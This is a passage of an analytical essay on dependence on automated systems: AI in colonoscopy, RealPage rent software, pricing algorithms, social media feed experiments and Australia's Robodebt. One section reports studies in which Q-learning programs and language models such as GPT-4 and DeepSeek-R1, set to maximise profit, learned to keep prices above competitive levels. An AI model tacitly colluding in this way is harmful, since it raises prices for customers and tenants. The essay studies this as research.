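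The Polish doctors were in nearly this position. The automatic switch made them practice without AI in almost half of their procedures, a larger share than in any of the simulated rules, but their detection rate still fell. So either the fall had little to do with AI, or AI affects attention in a way that unaided days do not prevent. The study therefore does not support an AI-free day for experienced doctors.

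Such a day may also cause doctors to miss adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If that is right, working without AI one day in five would leave adenomas undetected in about 1.6 more patients per 100. If the practice kept doctors' unaided detection rate six points higher and the software were unavailable 2% of the time, the extra skill would let them find adenomas during those outages in about 0.1 more patients per 100 overall. The benefit would compare better with the harm if practice also made doctors quicker to spot what the software misses, or if AI added as little as it did for the experienced Norwegians, in which case leaving it off would cause no additional misses.

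Doctors could instead practise on recordings of earlier colonoscopies, with the software's marks hidden. Because the recordings show real patients, they are less open to Bainbridge's objection that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. The results would also show which doctors were getting worse at spotting polyps. As a compromise, the US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often in quiet phases of a flight, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

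The case for compulsory practice is much stronger for students, because the purpose of homework is practice and nobody needs the finished exercises. Schools could have students practice more in class without AI, or give them a program like GPT Tutor that withholds the answer. But students can get around the tutor by opening another chatbot. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to prevent this.

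## Rents and fuel prices set by software

A doctor who loses skill may come to need AI to do the job well. Landlords and petrol stations that let software set their prices have reason to keep it even if they could manage without it, because it can raise their profits. Those extra profits may come from charging customers more.

### How RealPage's software arrives at a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of rent-setting software to American apartment landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on landlords' records of applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. Much of this information was confidential, and the software used it to price competing landlords' apartments.

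Models estimate how likely people are to apply for an apartment and how likely tenants are to renew. The software compares these forecasts with the building's target number of leases and recommends a rent. Suppose a building has eight two-bedroom apartments to let, and the forecast is ten applicants at $2,000 a month. The software can recommend a higher rent, at which it forecasts eight applicants. If someone lowers the target to six leases, the recommended rent goes up again.

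Rules called guardrails could override this calculation. The Justice Department alleged that the software never recommended a rent below a floor derived from competitors' data but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

Managers can reject the software's recommendations, but former RealPage employees quoted in ProPublica's *Rent going up?* said that managers adopted as many as 90% of them. In many of those cases, managers may have had the same price in mind already. RealPage also offered a feature that accepted recommendations automatically, which made the software's price the default.

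### The case against RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had agreed to share confidential information through the software and to use it in a way that aligned their prices. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that rivals could not compete without a similar pool of data. ProPublica reported that prosecutors cited a landlord that began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. We cannot tell how much of this increase the software caused without knowing how much other rents in the area rose.

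RealPage denies wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argues that the confidential data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents, and that using the data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Software that used only advertised rents might indeed aim too high, but his argument does not explain why the floor was firmer than the ceiling. At a conference with customers in 2021, after rents had risen by as much as 14.5%, one RealPage executive asked another, Andrew Bowen, what part the software had played. Bowen replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." He was promoting a product, so his remark is weak evidence of what the software did, but it fits poorly with the company's later defence.

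Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. Limits on price rises and price cuts must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own. RealPage may not stop managers from rejecting a recommendation or reward them for accepting one. An outside monitor will check its compliance for three years.

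RealPage paid no damages and says it had been making most of these changes for over a year. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government defended the deal in court against a group that wanted tougher enforcement. As of early July 2026, the judge had not given final approval.

On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million between tenants and 41 of the landlords, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. The landlords deny wrongdoing and the court did not rule on the allegations, so these estimates were never tested at trial. The tenants' claims against RealPage continue.

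In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners to recommend prices. California passed a law the same month that covers every industry and, among other things, bars companies from coercing others into adopting a price that a shared algorithm recommends.

### Programs that learn not to undercut

The case against RealPage rested on a shared supplier and confidential data, but programs can keep prices high without either. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed this with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. In the main simulation, two programs sold similar products, and each chose one of 15 prices in every period. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate.

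Each program kept a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the two sellers might have charged in the previous period, and a column for each price it could charge next. An entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price a after the pair of prices s. At the end of each period, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

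Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for that pair. δ sets the weight given to later profits, and α sets how far one result moves the entry. The program charges the price with the highest entry, except when it picks a price at random, which it does often at first and then less and less.

Suppose both programs charge a high price and each earns 140 per period. If δ is 0.95, earning 140 forever is worth 140 / (1 − 0.95), or 2,800. One program then happens to try a lower price, which also has an entry of 2,800. It takes customers from its rival and earns 170. But the rival will now cut its own price, so the best entry in the new row is only 2,660. The part in square brackets is 170 + 0.95 × 2,660, or 2,697. With α at 0.15, the entry for the lower price falls to 0.85 × 2,800 + 0.15 × 2,697, or about 2,785. The entry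 for the high price is still 2,800, so the program goes back to it, although nobody instructed it to avoid price cuts.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive)

The competitive profit is what each seller earns when neither could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly profit is what each would earn if one owner set both prices. If the observed profit is 140, the competitive profit 100 and the monopoly profit 150, Δ is (140 − 100) / (150 − 100), or 0.8. In the simulations with two sellers, Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the learning settings. In further runs, it averaged 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

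The high profits could mean that the programs had learned to collude, or that poor training had left them unable to find a more profitable lower price. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and both prices then rose back to their old levels, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first ended up worse off. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not respond to a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

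The main objection is that the programs learn far too slowly. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is eight years for a seller that changes its price every five minutes. A shop would be unlikely to tolerate years of partly random prices, and its costs and competitors would change in the meantime. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier, and that companies could train a program in a simulation first. But when they paired trained programs with unfamiliar partners, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. It recovered to almost its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

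### Language models as price setters

Language models come already trained, so a seller can use them immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a very similar market for 300 periods. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each copy received both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn.

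Prices ended above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on how the instructions were worded. One set mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, while the other, which repeated that profit came first, led to profits close to those of a monopoly. Some of the model's notes warned against starting a price war. To test the effect of such notes, the researchers went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced the model's notes with one of these warnings. Its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and notes in favour of undercutting lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore influenced prices, but too little to explain most of the behaviour.

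In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives a Δ of about 0.43.

Real competitors seldom use the same model with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, mostly with the open model DeepSeek-R1, in which two well-matched sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one seller pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less information about its rival's past prices. With more matched sellers, the markup was 36% for three, 11% for four and 3% for five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

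Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal information as support for the Justice Department's case against RealPage, but it supports the case only partly. In their experiment, one seller knew less than the other, whereas the settlement leaves all landlords with the same public information.

How a company connects a model to its shop can matter as much as which model it chooses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulated sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest takes every customer. Most ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price, though many needed hundreds of thousands of periods. Language models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high. But when they saw only a summary and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods, competition between them drove prices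 down. An authority that inspected only the model and its instructions could easily miss this difference.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines a real market, petrol stations in Germany. Clark and Ershov note that trade publications reported pricing software becoming widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes in measures of a station's pricing, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it reacted to its neighbours. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures changed within about four weeks. Roughly 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

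Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an owner might buy software just when local business is improving. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from decisions at its brand's headquarters, which should have little to do with conditions around any one station.

Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price, but only where there was a competitor nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but did not change if only one did, according to a 2020 version of the study. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, drivers would have paid about 2 cents a litre more. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only judged demand better should also have helped stations with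 no competitor.

The weak point is that nobody observed stations adopting the software. If the researchers mislabelled stations at random, the true effect is probably larger than they measured. A more serious error would occur if two neighbouring stations stopped competing for some other reason and changed their pricing habits at the same time, because the researchers would then mistake the new habits for adoption and attribute the lost competition to the software. The cluster of changes in mid-2017 makes this less likely as a general explanation. Using headquarters' decisions to predict which stations adopted the software also fails to isolate its effect if a brand bought it as part of a wider drive for higher margins.

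The study also does not show how the software worked. It may have learned by trial and error or followed a simple rule, such as immediately matching a neighbour's price rise. Either way, remedies like the RealPage settlement would not help drivers much, because pump prices are public and each station can track them with its own program. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand the programs and test them in simulated markets, which they could not do with human managers.

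### What keeps sellers using the software

By the removal test, most landlords depend little on pricing software, because they could go back to setting rents by hand. Even the largest could probably do so. Greystar manages over 820,000 units, according to Courthouse News. If 5% of those are empty and a person needs five minutes to price each one, pricing the empty units once a week would take about 3,400 hours, or 85 people working full time. Renewals would add to this, and staff who had only ever accepted the software's recommendations would need practice, but a company of that size could hire enough people and train them.

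The lawsuits have led to a partial test of removing the software. Willow Bridge, one of the landlords the government sued, agreed that within 180 days it would stop using outside software that prices its apartments with other landlords' confidential data. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), the company states that it can comply and will not plead hardship later. It is unlikely to have agreed if it expected its apartments to stand empty. But it has its own pricing program and may also use RealPage's revised products, so it has not had to set rents manually.

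Landlords seem to keep using the software mainly for the money. RealPage claimed in its advertising that Greystar's buildings with YieldStar had outperformed their markets by 4.8% in a downturn. Bowen told the 2021 conference that very few managers would raise rents by double digits in a month if they had to do it manually. If he was right, landlords are partly paying for rent increases that their staff could make themselves but would rather not.

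A seller can profit from pricing software without depending on it. In the earlier example, the two sellers earned 140 each. If they lost their programs and began to compete, each might earn only 100, but they would still serve their customers, who would pay less. By contrast, patients suffer when a hospital loses a system it depends on. Tenants would gain from any return to competition, though they could also lose something if the software had reduced the number of empty apartments.

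ProPublica found that ten companies managed 70% of the apartments in one Seattle neighbourhood, and that all ten used pricing software sold by RealPage. Tenants there could not easily avoid the software, which fits the fear behind gradual disempowerment that markets will respond less and less to what people want.

Sellers may also be reluctant to drop the software while their competitors use it. In the German towns with two stations, margins rose only where both had adopted it. If the effect also works in reverse, both stations would lose the extra margin if either returned to manual pricing. Each would therefore have a strong reason to keep the software, although either could go back to setting prices by hand.

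Profitable use of pricing software can turn into dependence over time. A landlord who borrowed heavily to buy buildings, assuming that rents would stay high, might go bankrupt without the extra income from the software. Even then, the landlord would need only the money, which could come from another source. An online shop with a million products whose costs change every day depends more clearly on the software itself, because its staff could not keep that many prices up to date by hand. This would be true even if the software added nothing to the shop's profit margins.

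## Social media feeds and political opinion

People who open a social media app see only the posts that software has chosen for them, and they rarely learn what it left out. Researchers have tested whether this selection affects political opinion by changing real users' feeds. Removing the ranking algorithm hardly changed anyone's views, but turning it on did change views in an experiment on X (formerly Twitter).

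### How X ranks posts

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. According to X's own description, some come from accounts the user follows and others from anywhere on the network. A model then makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as how likely this user is to like it, reply to it or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

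score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₀p₆₀

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first reaction, w₁ is its weight, and so on. (A few predictions are amounts, such as seconds of viewing.) In the code X released in August 2026, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Suppose the software is comparing three posts, and ignore all other reactions:

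| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| News story | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Angry political post | 4% | 6% | 0.02% | 0.27 | 0.03 |

At the current reply weight, the angry post comes first and the photo last. If X cut that weight to 1, the order would reverse, even though the posts and the user's habits had not changed. X multiplies the 234-point penalty for a report by the tiny probability that the user will report the post, rather than subtracting it in full each time somebody does, so it lowers the angry post's score by only about 0.05.

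The software then adjusts the scores. For example, it cuts the score of a post from a stranger by a quarter, and that of a second post by the same author by more than a third. Fifty posts go on to a final check, and about 35 reach the screen.

X changes its weights. Figures in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* imply that a reply had 54 times the weight of a like in 2023, but the ratio is now ten.

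In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers complained that the code X released early that year revealed too little to be useful. X added the weights in August, and Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes an X executive saying that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the same code with the same settings. Even complete code would not show how a feed affects people, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. The ranking and users' behavior affect each other, so measuring the feed's effects requires experiments.

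### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on a large set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, which included more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform and lasted three months. The researchers gave a random group a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the rest with the usual ranking.

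People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer insults and slurs. The researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. Other experiments in the project reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. These changes did not affect attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess. Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the results showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

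The experiments are good evidence that a chronological feed would not have calmed American politics within three months. They are weaker evidence that ranking had never influenced anyone, because the participants had already used ranked feeds for years when the experiments began.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved only hostile political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded, so the researchers did not need X's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the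 researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Given the margins of error, either difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four degrees.

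Piccardi and colleagues note that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by a similar amount. This comparison conveys the size of the effect but not how long it lasts, because the researchers did not survey participants again later. In surveys shown within the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

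The two effects were about equally large, which is odd because one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group while the other saw only 23% more. Chance could explain this, or the added posts may have been unusually provocative. Either way, we cannot tell from this result how much a platform would have to change its ranking to get a given effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

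Researchers at Twitter had long known that the platform's ranking of posts affected political reach. They had kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed for comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but the comparison did not measure users' opinions.

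Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did so with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept what they had. Their answers at the end were as follows:

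| Measure | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Kept algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative on all three measures. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21), about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not clearly change in any group.

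Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on any of these opinions. The group was large enough to detect one, because three times as many people had started with the algorithm on as with it off. The reported figures are consistent with a shift back of at most about 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect of switching it on.

Gauthier and colleagues' main explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first hundred posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, while political activists accounted for 22% and 27%. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Anyone who then returned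 to the chronological feed would still see posts from those accounts.

### Whether the influence wears off

The experiment does not establish whether the algorithm changes people's minds permanently, because no participant first switched it on and then off. Those who switched it off had chosen, or at least accepted, the ranked feed long before the study began. They may differ from people who preferred a chronological feed, who were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these traits, but they concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could partly explain it.

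The table provides some evidence that the algorithm's influence lasts. After seven weeks with the algorithm, newcomers gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along, and people who had just stopped using it still gave similar answers. Only the people who stayed with the chronological feed answered differently.

Followed accounts probably explain only part of this. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, less than any of the shifts in the table. Many people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one too, since it was the default. If its influence never faded, they should already have shifted before the experiment. They may have used it before X's ranking changed, or the influence may wear off over months or years.

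Experiments in which people leave a platform suggest that some of its influence can be undone. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which Americans who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Leaving Facebook removes posts from accounts that people already follow, while switching to a chronological feed does not. To test whether followed accounts sustain the influence, researchers could have people switch X's algorithm on for seven weeks and then off for seven more, and ask a random half to unfollow the accounts they had added. If only that half shifted back, followed accounts would be the cause, and users could undo the influence by unfollowing them.

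### Whether users steer the feed

Platforms can reply that users shape their own feeds, and data from X partly support this. The political content people saw depended far more on their own politics than on the algorithm. In the ranked feed, conservative posts made up 54% of the political content for Republicans and independents but only 9% for Democrats. The gap was almost the same in the chronological feed, at 52% and 5%.

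But the algorithm also affected which accounts people followed. Gauthier and colleagues assigned the feeds at random, so existing tastes alone cannot explain the additional conservative accounts that people followed. Most participants did not follow any such account, so the feed steered a minority on this measure.

Reactions are also a poor guide to what people want to see. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared their ranked feeds with their chronological ones. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to get into the ranked feed, apparently because people often react to what annoys them. The researchers built a tool that reorders posts by users' stated values, but they warn that it could create feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

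### What experiments on individuals can miss

All these experiments compared people who live in the same society. If politicians write angrier posts because replies raise a post's ranking, people with chronological feeds read those posts too, and hear about them on television. Suppose this shifts everyone's opinions by five points, and a user's own ranked feed adds one more. An experiment would find an effect of one point, because both groups would have shifted by five. This could be why Guess's team found so little, but their small result is not evidence that a larger shift occurred across society.

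An effect could also shrink when it reaches everyone. Activists who gain attention in an experiment compete with a few others for it, but activists cannot all gain attention at each other's expense. Their opponents may also notice and organise against them.

Researchers can use models to explore what would happen at a larger scale. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates changes that cover different shares of a platform's users. With a chronological feed, the simulated users react less on average but spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. That could matter to a little-known politician even if no voter's opinion changed. However, the simulated users cannot discover new accounts in the chronological feed, while real users can find them through friends or reposts.

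Researchers can also study changes that a platform makes for everyone. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three such changes, including one in 2021 that was meant to show people less political news. The estimated effect on the amount of political content in users' feeds was under 1%. But this estimate relies on a statistical forecast of what would have happened otherwise, and the amount of political news rises and falls for many reasons.

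A platform could get better evidence by choosing whole regions at random, changing how it ranks everyone's feed there for a year, and comparing those regions with the rest. People talk mostly to others nearby, so this would capture much of what they pass on to each other, along with some of the response of local politicians and newspapers. It would still miss any effect on national politics, because that effect would reach every region.

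### The European rule on feeds without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use a profile of the user. Magyar Nemzet's *Fontos határidőhöz érkezett a TikTok és a Facebook, lépniük kell Magyarországon* (2023) reports that TikTok introduced a feed of locally or globally popular videos for users who opt out of personalisation, while Facebook introduced an option to see posts from friends and followed pages in chronological order.

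Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without profiling, according to an official quoted in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). The other 99.8% may not all want TikTok to profile them, since the personalised feed is the default and some users may not know that they can change it. The feed without profiling may also be worse than it needs to be, because a list of globally popular videos ignores even the interests users would willingly share. Almost a quarter of the Americans in Gauthier and colleagues' sample had chosen X's chronological feed, which keeps the accounts they follow. TikTok could learn more about what people want by having new users pick a feed, with neither preselected, and letting them list their interests.

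On 6 November 2026 the European Commission went beyond opt-outs and challenged TikTok's default feed. In preliminary findings, it accused TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risk that the feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. The Commission objects that the feed gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. It wants TikTok to rely more on those requests and stop using viewing time as a signal. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the findings also matter for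 other large platforms with similar feeds.

The European Commission's finding that TikTok's "rabbit hole" video feeds violate EU digital rules is not final, and TikTok calls it "fundamentally inaccurate" in Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Világgazdaság notes that this was the fifth time the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules without yet fining it. The case concerns mental health, where an official said the evidence was strongest, rather than political opinion.

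Changing the ranking would still affect the political videos that almost every European TikTok user sees, whereas the right to opt out has affected one in 500. It might also undo more of the algorithm's influence than switching off the algorithm did on X. If the influence lasted on X because of the accounts people followed, it should fade faster on TikTok, where the main feed depends much less on whom people follow.

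## Automated welfare debts in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded that people repay alleged welfare debts unless they could show that they did not owe them. The central step of the scheme, widely known as Robodebt, was to divide a person's pay for the year by the number of fortnights. It used no machine learning. Before the scheme started, government lawyers had doubted that this calculation was consistent with the law.

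### How a year's pay became a debt

In Australia, benefits for people with little or no work depend on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office's records show what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared these records with what people declared, and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

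Robodebt cut out most of this work. When the two records differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, had no acceptable evidence or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the average in every fortnight, and counted the difference as a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty. It collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or using debt collectors. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme, and its overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

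A person might claim benefit for 13 fortnights without pay, then earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The year's pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person, who correctly declared no earnings while on benefit, appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 would get only A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. With the penalty, the person is billed A$6,435 but owes nothing.

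If the employer had given the dates of the job, the software would have divided A$26,000 by 13 and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years do not coincide. A student could receive benefits until the end of the course and then start full-time work in the same tax year.

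Honest answers could also lead to a debt. The letter asked people to confirm the employer's name and the amount, but someone who confirmed A$26,000 got no warning that the department would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system.

### The sums and the compensation

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Some recipients had been overpaid, but an average could not show who they were or how much they owed.

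The government agreed in 2020 to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. It paid another A$112 million under the 2021 settlement, which lawyers reopened after the Royal Commission revealed new documents. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

Under the settlement set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), most people who paid a wrongful debt can receive A$1,750 without further proof. Those who never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death.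 The last payments are due by July 2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government plans to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. If SBS calculated it that way, nearly three-quarters of the "cost" is money the government was never entitled to.

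### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, gave the first warning in late 2014. They pointed out that the law required the department to look at actual fortnightly income. A memo to ministers in February 2015 therefore stated that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

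The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared this proposal. The Royal Commission had also blamed Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, for failing to ask why the legal problem had vanished. The anti-corruption body cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct, but that is a narrower question than whether he did his job properly.

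From September 2016 Human Services sent out 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files it used to review in a year. By January newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and there was a report of a suicide. Colleen Taylor, who checked cases for the department, emailed its head in February 2017 that the department's way of assessing income had changed dramatically, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reports that she retired that July, after managers had ignored her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that a tax office director asked Human Services to "cease and desist" from using the tax data until it could give assurances about how it used them, and that the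 department refused.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, might have stopped the scheme in 2017, but in April that year he reported that it followed the law. Ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. The anti-corruption investigators later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled him. They did not recommend prosecuting her or Withnell, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

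Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge a debt, repeatedly ruled that averaged pay could not prove that anyone owed money. Human Services neither appealed these rulings nor changed its method. It corrected the debts of people who complained and went on averaging everyone else's pay. Because the tribunal did not publish the rulings, the next person to complain was unlikely to know of them.

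In August 2018 a law firm advised Social Services, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version. Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first one's debt as zero, hoping to end her case, but government lawyers suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser. In September he advised that an average alone could not establish a debt. The government gave up the second case and announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts on that basis.

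### Why the right to object was worth so little

Officials could work out an averaged debt on paper, and their own lawyers had spotted the flaw before the first letter went out, so technical opacity played no part in this. Recipients did not know how the department had calculated their debts because the notices did not explain it. The department could have fixed that with a one-page explanation, whereas the developer of a large AI model often cannot explain the model's outputs in this way.

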